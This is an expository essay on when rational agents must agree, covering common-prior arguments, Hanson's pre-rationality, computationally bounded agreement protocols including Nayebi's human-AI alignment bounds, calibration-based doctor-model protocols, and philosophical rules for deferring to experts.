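*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) collects several arguments for a common prior. One is that it would be disturbing if jurors' honest opinions depended on personal traits unrelated to what they knew about the crime. Another starts from the usual requirement that people's credences today should follow from yesterday's credences and whatever they have learned since, which means that yesterday's self and today's self share a prior. If they must share it because one self caused the other, then parents and children must share a prior too, and so must all humans, through common ancestors.

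Most people would stop well before that and allow priors to differ from conception onward. Cowen and Hanson reply that DNA has no room to encode separate opinions on most topics people argue about. It might have room for a tendency to think that one reasons better than other people. That tendency, combined with chance influences on each person's beliefs, could produce any number of disagreements.

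Cowen and Hanson think this is roughly what happens, and that people already disapprove of it. Suppose John believes, without any evidence, that he reasons better than Mary. He also accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasoned better. But John's chance of being right depends on things like his experience and education. Once those are known, it should make no difference whether he is John or Mary. People apply this standard when they criticise a school administrator for giving a prize to his own son. Yet in one survey cited in their paper, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people are breaking rules they expect others to follow.

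Even if this is right, it rules out only one kind of prior. Nora and Felix could disagree about the researchers without either feeling superior to the other. The argument also allows for a strong reasoner who has evidence of being strong. Suppose John, who is short-sighted, and Mary, who has perfect vision, both glimpse a speeding car. Both should give more weight to what Mary saw. Her eyesight is information they can both use without giving up a common prior.

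### Objections to the assumption

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own preferences but not that they have their own probabilities, even though Savage's theory of choice derives both separately for each person. An obvious answer is that a probability, unlike a preference, concerns something that is true or false. Cowen and Hanson add that evidence hardly ever settles a question completely, so if any prior were allowed, almost any belief would be too. This is a good reason to limit priors, though the limits could still allow more than one.

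Morris also argues from the agreement theorem that a theory assuming common priors will miss something important about the world. If people had common priors, they could never publicly disagree, but apparently rational people do so all the time. Cowen and Hanson would say that these people are not as rational as they appear. Lederman's examples suggest another reply, since his agents share a prior but still disagree openly because something else is not common knowledge. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which of the theorem's assumptions has failed.

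A more basic objection is that there may be no prior, since nobody remembers a time before they had any information. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, considers two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the model describes only what people believe now, about the world and about each other's beliefs. Gul argues that the prior stage is then meaningless, so nobody can interpret an assumption about it. On the second, the model describes a real earlier stage. Gul regards this reading as distinctly un-Bayesian and finds the common prior problematic here too.

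In a reply, Aumann maintained that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Cowen and Hanson explain that the prior can then be counterfactual, meaning what someone would believe if they knew only that the actual state was one of the states on the list. Hédoin (2016) is unconvinced and calls Aumann's defence purely formal in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*.

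The assumption can also be defined without any earlier stage. Several economists worked on this, including Bonanno and Nehring in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996). According to the main result, as presented in Hellman's *Almost Common Priors*, when there are finitely many states, people's present credences could have come from a common prior unless there is a bet that they all expect to gain from, and it is common knowledge that they do. The hikers at 50% and 86% can make such a bet. The first could sell the second a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if the shrub is poison oak. The first would expect to gain $20 and the second about $16, so their credences can't have come from a common prior.

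This seems to answer Gul's worry about what the assumption means. But it doesn't show that rational people have to satisfy the assumption, because neither hiker has broken any law of probability. A bookmaker could profit from the pair by buying the ticket from the first hiker for $55 and selling it to the second for $80, but that gives the hikers a reason to agree only if they care about their combined winnings.

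### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to derive common priors from what a single person can consistently believe. If you believed that fleas sing, and then learned that you believed it only because an experimenter had altered your brain, you would probably want to drop the belief. Everyone's prior came from some process, whether through genes, culture or something else, and Hanson asks what a rational person can think about that process.

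Standard models have no way to ask this, because they treat everyone's prior as common knowledge. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier point of view, from which a person doesn't yet know which prior anyone will get. From there, the person has a pre-prior, which gives a probability to each combination of a state of the world and an assignment of priors to people. Different people can have different pre-priors. The argument for common priors then has three premises:

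1. A person can have coherent beliefs about how the assignment of priors might have gone, and a pre-prior q can represent them.
2. Learning which priors everyone got should take the person from the pre-prior to their own prior. This is the pre-rationality condition. For any event E, q(E | my prior is P and yours is P′) = P(E).
3. E would have been just as likely if the two priors had been swapped. That is, q(E | mine is P and yours is P′) = q(E | mine is P′ and yours is P).

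The second premise implies that the left side of the last equation is P(E) and the right side is P′(E), so the two priors give E the same probability. If the third premise holds for every event, the two priors are the same.

Hanson illustrates this with two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose one gives an infinite universe a probability of 70% and the other gives it 40%. If the first astronomer is pre-rational, her pre-prior must give an infinite universe 70% if she gets her actual prior, and 40% if she gets her colleague's. So she has to believe that she would have had her colleague's prior only in circumstances where an infinite universe was less likely. Once she knows her own prior, she learns nothing more from her colleague's, because only her own appears on the right side of the condition.

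That is a strange belief about a prior that came from her genes, because siblings get their genes by the same random process, which has nothing to do with the size of the universe. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums up what the astronomer would have to think as "my prior had special origins".

Hanson's argument allows people to keep different priors if they are prepared to disagree about where those priors came from. But he thinks most human disagreements have nothing to do with the origins of priors.

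### Agents whose priors came from a bad process

Wei Dai, who wrote two commentaries on Hanson's paper, objects using the example of a robot. Its programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will expect other coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the robot ends up with two-thirds. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that heads would have been less likely if it had been given the other prior. But it knows that the programmer's coin has no effect on other coins. Wei Dai concludes that pre-rationality requires an agent to believe that a rational process created it, which might not be true.

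Abram Demski discusses the dispute in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* and quotes Hanson's answer that the agent just has to take account of how it was created, and that it doesn't matter much whether its creator was rational. On Demski's reading, people who learn that a genetic accident made them more optimistic than average should move towards the average for their species. The robot should presumably move to one-half.

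But the laws of probability don't require the robot to do this. It can learn all about the programmer's coin and keep its probability at two-thirds, because it considers that coin irrelevant to the others. Demski shares Hanson's sense that something is wrong with the robot, but doesn't know how to turn this into a rule.

The discussion under Demski's post helps explain why. If the programmer made many robots, about half would put the probability of heads at two-thirds and half at one-third. Moving them all to one-half would reduce their average squared error by 1/36, whatever the true frequency of heads, so an outsider considering all the robots would recommend it. But a robot at two-thirds would expect the move to make it less accurate, because it expects two-thirds to be the most accurate figure.

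Hanson replied that it is too much to ask for a method of becoming fully rational from any starting point, and that researchers have to collect constraints on rationality one at a time. Demski thinks this is fair for now, but that it would count against the pre-rationality condition if nobody could ever explain how an agent comes to satisfy it.

There is a further problem even for an agent with a good prior. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism, which might have been anything from expecting disaster around every corner to expecting heaven. If a sober programmer sets up another AI sensibly, that AI might think that a drunk programmer would have given it foolish, mistaken beliefs. This seems like the right thing to think. But Hanson accepts that an agent who thinks this way is not pre-rational, because pre-rationality requires it to trust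 whatever prior it might have been given.

The argument for common priors needs this requirement, which looks like its weakest part. If the condition applied only to an agent's actual prior, Wei Dai's robot would easily satisfy it. But then the agent would not have to trust the other prior, so nothing would follow from imagining a swap.

The third premise is also less plausible for minds with very different origins. Siblings get their priors from the same genetic lottery, but an evolved mind and a designed one do not. Demski suspects that Hanson mentioned the species average because the argument might not extend further, for instance to aliens. Two such minds could keep different priors and still be pre-rational if each believed that its own origins had made its prior more accurate than the other's. They would then disagree about their origins and could look for evidence about them.

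### Priors that are nearly common

Even people with different priors may be limited in what they can disagree about. Hellman gives an example with eight possible states and two agents. The first agent gives states 1 to 4 a total probability of 44%, and the second gives them 25%. The first then learns which of {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8} contains the actual state, and the second learns whether it is in {1,2,3,4} or {5,6,7,8}. They now have the same credences as if both had started by treating all eight states as equally likely, so Aumann's theorem applies to them even though they never shared a prior. Each agent's prior differed from equal weights only in how much probability it gave to each set that agent could later tell apart, and this stopped mattering once the agent learned which set contained the actual state.

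How far the agents can disagree therefore depends on how close together their priors could have been, given what they believe now. For two agents, Hellman's measure amounts to the largest difference, on any event, between the closest pair of priors that fit their present credences. If that difference is five percentage points, credences that are common knowledge can differ by at most five points. The measure also limits betting. If it were less than one in a billion, a bet from which both sides were known to expect a gain of more than a few pennies could require stakes of billions of dollars.

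The distance between the priors has to be measured only over the states that the agents' common knowledge leaves open, and this can make a large difference. Suppose two doctors both think there is a 98% chance that a patient has a cold. One splits the remaining 2% equally between two rare diseases, while the other gives 1.9% to the first disease and 0.1% to the second. Their priors never differ by more than 0.9 percentage points on any event. But if a test rules out a cold, one doctor will give the first disease a 50% chance and the other will give it 95%. Acemoglu and colleagues' fragile agreements break down in a similar way, when something happens that both people thought very unlikely.

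Hellman also proves that enough information will always lead to credences that could have come from a common prior, provided that neither agent rules out any possible state in advance. With two agents and eight states, this takes at most seven steps. In each step, at least one agent learns to tell apart some states that they couldn't before. The maximum number of steps doesn't depend on how far apart the agents started, but it grows with the number of states, so it could be enormous for any realistic question. Aran Nayebi has designed a protocol for reaching agreement without a common prior, but running it also takes communication and computation.

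The information must also distinguish between the possibilities still in dispute. Nora and Felix could read published trials forever without learning whether the drug works or is useless and the researchers are biased. An independent audit of the researchers would help them more.

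## Agreement between agents with limited and unequal computation

Suppose a teacher asks Alice and Bob whether the fifth digit of 3,847 × 6,219 is a 4. Alice works out that the product is 23,924,493, so she is certain it is. Bob can't multiply large numbers in his head, so he gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. An audit would not help them agree, because they already have the same evidence and differ only in that Alice has done the calculation.

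### Agents who see every consequence

Aumann's model can't represent this disagreement. The product is the same in every possible state, so the event that its fifth digit is a 4 contains all the states and has probability 1 in every cell. The model therefore implies that Bob should have been certain of the digit before Alice spoke. It assumes that agents are certain of everything that follows from what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. One agent can have more evidence than another, which the model represents with smaller cells, but no agent can be better at drawing inferences.

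The same assumption makes empirical questions look easier than they are. Bhattacharya (2022) points out in *Posteriors in Limited Time* that agents in the standard model in effect have a table with the probability of every event and do any remaining calculation instantly. Agents who know only the probabilities of individual states have to add them up to find the probability of an event. If m yes-or-no variables describe a state, computing a single posterior can take about 2^(m−1) additions, which is about 560 trillion for 50 variables.

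People avoid most of this work by ignoring what is irrelevant. Two house buyers, for example, need recent local prices and can ignore sales in other countries. But Bhattacharya argues that to verify that those sales are irrelevant, the buyers would need access to every event in the model. They would then have the same complete information, and their agreement would be trivial. This standard seems too strict for real buyers, who rely on such shortcuts without proving that they work. The argument also covers only exact posteriors, not approximations.

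Cowen and Hanson note that one way to drop logical omniscience is to add impossible states to the list. Bob's list could include states in which the fifth digit is a 7, although arithmetic rules them out. Bob would then eliminate those states after hearing Alice's answer, just as the hiker changes belief about the shrub after hearing from the botanist. But someone still has to choose which impossible states to include and assign each a probability, and Bob still has to update perfectly over the longer list.

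### Disagreements between would-be Bayesians

Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers agents who want the credences of a perfect Bayesian but lack the computing power to work them out. They can make any errors, and their errors can differ from state to state. Hanson requires only that they apply some simple consistency checks. For example, someone who thinks that their estimates are five points too high on average should lower them by five points.

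Two such agents with a common prior can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree, by a similar amount, about their average errors. A simplified argument follows from Aumann's proof. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice puts an event E at 70% and Bob puts it at 40%. Let M again be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. If both had calculated perfectly, each agent's credences across M would have averaged P(E | M). If P(E | M) is 50%, Alice is 20 points too high on average and Bob is 10 points too low. Whatever P(E | M) is, their average errors differ by 30 points, the size of their disagreement. If Alice has checked her estimates and expects no average error, she must think Bob's are 30 points too low on average.

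An average error, like the fifth digit of the product, doesn't depend on which state is actual. Alice can learn from her private evidence where in M she is, but that evidence is irrelevant to an average over all of M. So she can't fully defend her position by saying that she has seen something Bob hasn't. Hanson's thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, compares this to a disagreement between two people who always use different estimates of π and are fully aware of each other's methods.

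The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two will agree. According to Cowen and Hanson, these agents can agree to disagree about a fact only if they would also do so about something that is the same in every state. Alice and Bob might well disagree about such a thing, as they did about the multiplication. The theorem does show that they should be arguing about who reasons better. Their exact average errors would be harder to calculate than the original answer, since they involve every state in M. A record of past estimates gives some indication of these errors if the past cases were similar.

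Cowen and Hanson also give a reason to listen to someone who has no extra evidence. Anyone's estimate depends partly on their style of analysis, the assumptions they chose and whatever they were thinking about recently. A person who doesn't know which of these influences are most reliable should average over many of them, and another person's opinion is a sample of influences they haven't tried. This argument is persuasive when both people reason about equally well. But if Alice has checked her multiplication and knows that Bob is guessing, averaging her answer with his would make it worse.

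### Imitating a perfect Bayesian

Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate a conversation between perfect Bayesians by sampling states rather than considering all of them, much as a pollster questions only some voters. This works even when each state takes 10,000 bits to describe and there are 2^10,000 states.

He gives the agents two subroutines. One computes the quantity they are discussing for a given state, and the other picks a random state from any cell of either agent's initial partition. Alice can estimate her credence by sampling states from her own cell and averaging the results. About 740 samples will bring her estimate within five percentage points of the exact figure 95% of the time, however many states the cell contains.

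Interpreting Bob's reply takes more work. To estimate what he would have said in each state she has sampled, Alice must also sample from the cell he would have been in. His reply would have depended on how he interpreted her previous message, so she has to simulate that interpretation too. Each message adds another layer to this tree of samples.

Sampling errors cause a further problem if the agents send short messages such as "high", "medium" and "low". Suppose the line between medium and high is at 60% and Alice's exact credence is 60.001%. A perfect Bayesian would say "high", but Alice would need an enormous number of samples to tell which side of the line she was on. Aaronson has the agents add a little random noise to their estimates before choosing a message. A perfect Bayesian at 60.001% would then say "high" about half the time, and an agent who estimated 59.9% would say it almost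 as often. The noise hides the sampling error, and perfect Bayesians who add it can still reach agreement after a similar number of messages.

The agents could cheat by ignoring their evidence and both saying 50%. To rule this out, Aaronson imagines a referee with unlimited computing power who sees everything the agents know and a transcript of what they said. The agents pass if the referee can barely do better than chance at telling them from perfect Bayesians. Aaronson models this test on Alan Turing's argument that a perfect imitation of thinking is thinking.

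The number of subroutine calls doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 64 billion for agreement within five percentage points with probability 90%. Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical, though he expects that others could improve it considerably.

So a huge number of possibilities is not enough by itself to prevent agreement. But the procedure wouldn't help Bob with the multiplication, because it assumes he can already evaluate the quantity in any state. The fifth digit is the same in every state, so one evaluation would give him the answer. The procedure also requires each agent to sample from the other's cells, so a weaker reasoner would still have trouble modelling a stronger one.

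### What it costs to start without a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this approach to agents who don't share a prior. It treats getting AI systems to act on human values as a problem of agreement. A group of N humans and AIs must agree on M quantities, such as how honest or harmless a response is. Each quantity depends on which of D possible states is actual, and the agents want their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

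In Nayebi's protocol, the agents exchange estimates until their credences could have come from a common prior, which Hellman's result guarantees will eventually happen. They adopt that prior and continue with a version of Aaronson's protocol. The total number of messages is at most of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The term containing D arises because the agents start without a common prior. It makes the bound grow in proportion to D, the number of states, whereas Aaronson's bound on messages didn't depend on that number. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is about a billion.

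The paper is a revision of Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), with a new title and new bounds. It also shows that, for some questions and priors, every protocol needs at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication. With two agents and one question this is very little, so the bound is a serious obstacle only when there are a great many agents or quantities. Nayebi concludes that trying to agree on all human values at once is intractable, and that people should choose a short list of them.

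A stronger lower bound, of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, does grow with the number of states, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. But this bound covers only protocols that construct a common prior in a particular way and in which each bit changes the likelihoods by no more than a fixed factor. Other protocols might avoid it.

All of these bounds are for agents with unlimited computing power. For limited agents, Nayebi counts running time and assigns humans and AIs separate times for evaluating a state and for sampling one. In a 2026 talk about the paper, Nayebi said that it often takes longer to query a human than an AI. The formula adds these times and multiplies the sum by the number of steps. If a human needs a minute for each operation and an AI needs a millisecond, the sum is two minutes and two milliseconds, so making the AI a thousand times faster would save almost no time.

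The number of steps can be exponential in D and enormous even with a common prior. In Nayebi's worked case, one human and one AI share a prior and discuss a single quantity between 0 and 1. Their estimates need to be within 0.5 of each other only half the time. The two must also imitate perfect Bayesians closely enough that any test a referee applies gives results within 50 percentage points of those for perfect Bayesians. The bound on the number of subroutine calls has about 19 trillion digits.

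This is an upper bound for a general procedure that has to work for any question and any priors. Particular agents may need far fewer steps, so the bound doesn't show that limited agents can't agree in practice. Two agents who both said 0.5 would agree immediately. The procedure needs so many steps because the agents must also imitate perfect Bayesians.

Nayebi argues that if agreement is slow for ideal reasoners, it can only be slower for real ones. That holds if both face the same task, but real agents can often choose an easier one. Nayebi also thinks people can reach agreement if they limit what they try to agree on and use the problem's structure.

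There is also a lower bound for limited agents who rely on sampling. If their priors differ only over a state with a probability of one in a million, they will need around a million random samples to have a good chance of finding it, and more if the state is rarer. Nayebi infers that people overseeing AI systems should concentrate on the situations where safety matters most rather than try to cover everything evenly. An agent who already knows about the rare state could tell the other about it and save them the search.

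### Calibration in place of Bayesian rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires only that agents satisfy a form of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, rather than imitate Bayesians. Its main example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has been trained on far more patients, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the two take turns stating a probability for a new patient's diagnosis until their figures are within ε of each other. Both then receive the correct diagnosis.

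The condition they must satisfy is called conversation calibration. Let p_k be the probability stated in round k of a conversation, and let y be 1 if the patient turns out to have the disease and 0 if not. For every round k and every pair of figures v and v′, the condition says that

average of y, over days when p_k = v and p_(k−1) = v′, is v

If the model predicts 70% in reply to the doctor's 40%, then 70% of the patients on such days should have the disease. The doctor's replies to the model must meet the same standard. This condition depends only on the two latest predictions, whereas a perfect Bayesian's predictions would have to be right on average given everything said so far. If both parties give their predictions to the nearest five points, there are 441 pairs to keep track of in each round.

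This is enough for the two to reach agreement, because every correction makes the predictions more accurate. On the days when the doctor predicts 40% and the model then predicts 70%, the doctor's average squared error is 0.30 and the model's is 0.21. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 gap between their predictions. The rest of the argument works like Aaronson's for perfect Bayesians and gives the same limit, so they agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days.

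The doctor and the model don't need a common prior, or any prior at all. Bayesians who start from a correct prior satisfy the condition, so the theorem covers them as a special case. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for converting any predictive model into one that is conversation calibrated with any partner. The doctor has to be calibrated too, and the method can't ensure that.

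Even Bob could meet this standard. If the teacher asks him about many different products and he always assigns each possible fifth digit a 10% probability, he will be about right on average. The laws of probability would require him to say 0 or 100% every time. If Alice then gives one digit 100% and is always right when she does, he can move to 100% without learning to multiply.

The doctor might name a treatment instead of a probability. The two then agree when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. They reach agreement within 1/(εδ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. For ε of 0.05 and δ of 0.1, the limit is 200 rounds, compared with 4,000 for probabilities. The limit doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes.

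These guarantees require a long series of cases whose outcomes the parties eventually learn. They also hold only on average, so they provide little assurance about a one-off question or an unusual patient. A party can also be calibrated without contributing anything. If the model is calibrated, a doctor who simply repeats its figure will be calibrated too, and they will agree at once, but without using the doctor's own observations.

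### When the conversation pools what the agents know

Collina and colleagues address this problem in *Collaborative Prediction* by requiring more of each party. Across all the days when the doctor gave a certain figure in reply to a certain figure from the model, no simple rule based on the doctor's own observations should have predicted better than the doctor's figure. The model must meet the same condition with its own data. A doctor who just repeats the model's figure would fail this test if the doctor's observations were useful.

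The result also requires a weak-learning condition. If some rule that uses both parties' information predicts better than a constant guess, then some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat a constant guess, at least slightly. This holds, for example, if the rules are weighted sums. Suppose one person knows the size of a house and another knows its neighbourhood. If a weighted sum of size and neighbourhood helps to predict the price, at least one of those two facts must help by itself.

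Suppose the conversation has settled, and consider the days when both parties ended at 60%. Neither party can improve on a constant guess of 60% using their own information, so by the weak-learning condition, no rule that combines their information can improve on it either. Their final predictions are therefore as accurate as those of the best combined rule of the kind considered. The two coins from earlier don't satisfy the condition, because seeing one coin gives no information about whether they match.

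Agents who don't insist on agreement may be able to do better. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find short conversations that lead to good decisions. Finding one is hard even if Alice can send only a single bit. With 100 possible observations, she has 2^100 ways to choose which ones make her send a 1.

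The method sorts each agent's observations into groups, and the agents tell each other which groups their observations belong to. It chooses the groups so that replacing every reward with an average for its group would hardly affect the results of any short conversation. If the best possible protocol needs C bits to reach some level of reward, the method comes close to that level with a number of bits that is exponential in C but doesn't depend on how many observations are possible. An efficient method that always makes perfect decisions can't avoid this exponential growth unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

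By comparison, agreement can work very badly. Bedaywi and colleagues construct problems in which two agents immediately agree on the best action but receive a reward of only 2^(−C/2). When C is 10, that is about 0.03 out of a maximum of 1. The agents can guarantee at least this much by continuing until their choice would never change again, but the number of rounds needed can grow in proportion to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, an agent could finish far sooner by stating its observation outright, which takes 20 bits.

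The method assumes less structure than the weak learning condition, which already implies that a short, useful conversation exists. However, it requires the agents to know the probability of every pair of observations. Its running time is polynomial in the number of possible observations, but that number could be extremely large for an agent with rich evidence.

How much the agents tell each other also matters. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares agents who exchange probabilities with agents who only name the action they favour. In one example, Alice's evidence puts the chance that the answer is yes at 70%. Bob's evidence moves it to either 85% or 55%. If it is 55%, another piece of Alice's evidence moves it to 65% or 45%. When they exchange probabilities, Alice can tell that Bob is at 55%, and she changes her answer to no if she reaches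 45%. When they only say yes or no, Bob says yes at both 85% and 55%, so Alice can't tell which it is and keeps answering yes. Counting the mirror-image cases in which she starts with no, the pair chooses the wrong action a quarter of the time.

The advantage depends on the probabilities being reliable. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving pairs of AI agents different views of the same maze. Language models that stated their probabilities in words often did no better than those that only named an action. A speaker might be overconfident or shift towards whatever the previous speaker said.

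The researchers corrected for this by learning from past conversations how often an action was right after each combination of reports. This consistently improved the language models' decisions. In principle, a speaker who says 90% only when they believe 70% is as useful as a calibrated one, provided the hearer has enough past cases to learn the difference. But if the speaker says 90% both when they believe 70% and when they believe 95%, no correction can recover which they meant.

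## What it means to treat another mind as an expert

People who check the weather forecast normally hear one number and adopt it, rather than trading estimates with the forecaster until the two agree. This is deference, which means letting another's credence fix or guide one's own. Philosophers have proposed several rules for what it requires.

### Elga's two rules

Elga starts with a trusted weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, the listener's should be 60% too. More exactly, a hearer with credences P treats an advisor as an expert on a subject if, for every claim H about that subject and every set of credences P′ that the advisor might have,

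P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

In Aumann's model, a hearer should follow this rule if the advisor shares the hearer's prior and knows everything the hearer knows. Calibration can also justify it, as Roussos (2020) notes in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*. A hearer who knows that the forecaster is calibrated, and knows nothing else relevant about today, has good reason to adopt her figure.

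The rule relies on both the forecaster's information and her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. If she is drunk, she may have excellent data and still draw the wrong conclusion. If she says 5% because she doesn't know that her listener has been seeding the clouds, she is reasoning well but lacks an important fact. For cases like the cloud-seeder's, Elga proposes the guru rule:

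P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is the relevant information that the hearer has and the advisor lacks. Suppose the forecaster would put rain at 70% if she knew that someone had seeded the clouds. The cloud-seeder should then adopt 70% rather than 5%. The simplest way to learn that figure is to tell her about the seeding and ask again.

People can apply the same rules to their own future opinions. Under the Reflection Principle, they should treat their future selves as experts, and philosophers now use "Reflection" for the expert rule in general. But someone who had sushi for breakfast may expect to forget it within a year, and that is no reason to doubt it now. The guru rule gives the right answer here, because the future self would be confident about the sushi if given today's memory of it.

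Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. A listener should expect snow if a weather forecaster does, but should conclude that she has gone mad if she expects it to rain eggplants. Listeners also can't be certain that they have chosen a good advisor.

### Better evidence and better judgement

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes between experts who have more evidence and experts who are better at assessing it. This distinction matches the one between a gap in evidence and a gap in inference.

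Someone whose only advantage is having more evidence is worth following if that evidence includes everything the hearer knows. Christensen's friend should believe him about his breakfast because he remembers it, but his opinion about what a greasy frying pan proves is no better than hers. From someone who is better at assessing evidence, the hearer needs this second sort of opinion, about what the evidence supports. The forecaster can say how likely rain is if someone seeded the clouds, even if she has no idea whether anyone did. The guru rule uses this kind of conditional credence.

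When Alice and Bob have the same evidence, X is empty and the rules give the same result. Bob should adopt Alice's certainty about the fifth digit of the product.

Neither rule works well when the hypothesis is one the reader has never considered. Roussos imagines someone who has never thought about a hurricane in London opening a weather app and seeing a 30% chance that one will hit the city on Thursday. To follow the expert rule by ordinary Bayesian updating, this person would already need a credence in the hurricane conditional on each figure the app might show, and they have no such credences. Roussos proposes treating the report as an outside constraint, so that the person sets their new credence to 30% directly and adjusts their other beliefs to fit.

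### Experts who doubt that they are experts

The expert rule also fails when the expert doubts that they are the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. Their example can be retold with two doctors, Anna and Ben. One of them is the expert on a disease, but neither is sure which. Anna is 70% confident that she is the expert, and Ben is 40% confident that Anna is. A patient knows all this and wants to defer to whichever doctor is the expert.

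Suppose the patient learns that the expert's credences are Anna's. The patient should then be certain that Anna is the expert. But the expert rule requires the patient to adopt Anna's own credence that she is the expert, which is 70%. The patient can't do both, so nobody can follow the rule without being certain that the expert has no such doubts, which would rule out deferring to many sensible people.

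Several philosophers, including Hall, have favoured a repair called New Reflection:

P(H | expert has P′) = P′(H | expert has P′)

The hearer now adopts the opinion the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. This resembles the guru rule, with the expert's identity as the extra information X. If Anna learned that she was the expert, she would be certain of it, so her credence would match the patient's.

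Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too weak. Suppose instead that each doctor is only 20% confident of being the expert, and the patient is undecided between them. Whichever doctor is the expert thinks the other one probably is. Either doctor would become certain of the truth on learning it, and so would the patient, so the patient satisfies New Reflection. Yet the expert's actual opinion about who the expert is always favors the wrong doctor, so the expert would always lose an even-money bet on it. New Reflection allows this because it puts almost no limit on what the hearer thinks of the expert's current opinions.

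### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make decisions using the expert's credences and one's own goals. Whatever the options, one must expect to do at least as well by relying on the expert's credences as by relying on one's own.

The patient shouldn't defer in this sense to doctors who are each 20% confident of being the expert, because following the expert would lose the even-money bet every time, while guessing would lose it only half the time. If Anna is instead 90% confident that she is the expert and Ben is 80% confident that he is, whichever of them is the expert will win the bet, so the patient should be happy to let that person decide. The expert rule still fails in this case because the expert is still modest.

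There is an equivalent condition, called total trust, that doesn't mention decisions. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

hearer's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

So a hearer who learns only that the expert expects at least two inches of rain should also expect at least two inches. The condition allows the hearer's estimate to be higher than the expert's. With the original doctors, a patient who learns that the expert gives Anna a probability of at least 70% can become certain that it is Anna.

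For two doctors, total trust holds exactly when two conditions are met. First, the patient's credence that Anna is the expert equals one of the doctors' credences or lies between them. Second, each doctor's credence lies between the other doctor's and the certainty they would have if they learned that they were the expert. The original pair meet the second condition, because Anna's 70% lies between Ben's 40% and 100%, and Ben's 40% lies between Anna's 70% and zero. A patient who starts at 50% can therefore defer to them, but one who starts at 80% can't, because both doctors' credences are lower. When each doctor is only 20% confident of being the expert, Anna's 20% is not between Ben's 80% and 100%, so no undecided patient should defer.

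Total trust has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no claims. Dorst had earlier suggested that trusting the expert on every claim, including conditional ones, would be enough, but a computer search found a counterexample. It has three possible states, to which the hearer gives probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The hearer trusts the expert on every claim, but the expert is sure to accept a bet that wins 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. By the hearer's probabilities, taking that bet loses 0.26 on average.

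### Why deference goes with expected accuracy

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people always expect to score best by giving their honest estimate, as they do with squared error.

An expert who is more accurate only as measured by squared error may not deserve this trust. In a simplified version of an example from Dorst and colleagues, a hearer is 20% confident that someone has an infection. A doctor will say 100% if the person has it and 40% if not. The hearer expects a squared error of 0.16 from their own estimate and about 0.13 from the doctor's. But suppose treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of infection is above 30%. The doctor will recommend it every time, and the hearer thinks 80% of those treatments would be unnecessary. On a measure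 that depends mainly on which side of 30% an estimate falls, the hearer expects to be more accurate than the doctor.

Some philosophers think that squared error is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting an expert to be more accurate isn't enough to justify handing the expert every decision. The infection example seems a good reason to want more than a lower squared error before handing them all over.

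The link between total trust and decisions also depends on there being finitely many possible states. In *Deference and Infinite Frames*, Weatherson (2026) describes a coin that someone flips until it lands tails. If this takes n flips, the expert learns only that it took at least n. There are infinitely many bets, and bet k pays 2^k if there were more than k flips. By the expert's credences, bet n is as good as any other, but choosing it always pays nothing. The hearer totally trusts this expert, yet would expect to do better by choosing any single bet in advance than by letting the expert choose bet n. Weatherson grants that unlimited prizes are known to cause paradoxes. In another of the paper's examples, the prizes are limited, and the hearer would let the expert decide but doesn't totally trust them.

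### Trusting an overconfident forecaster about rain

Most deference is limited to particular subjects. A person might trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether week-old bananas should be thrown out. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference. It allows a hearer to trust an expert without adopting their estimate, even if the expert isn't modest.

In a version of one of their examples, a forecaster always puts the chance of rain at 100%, 60% or 0%. It always rains on the quarter of days when she says 100%, and never on the quarter when she says 0%. On the remaining days she says 60%, but it rains on only half of them. Someone who knows this record and hears her say "60%" should put the chance of rain at 50%.

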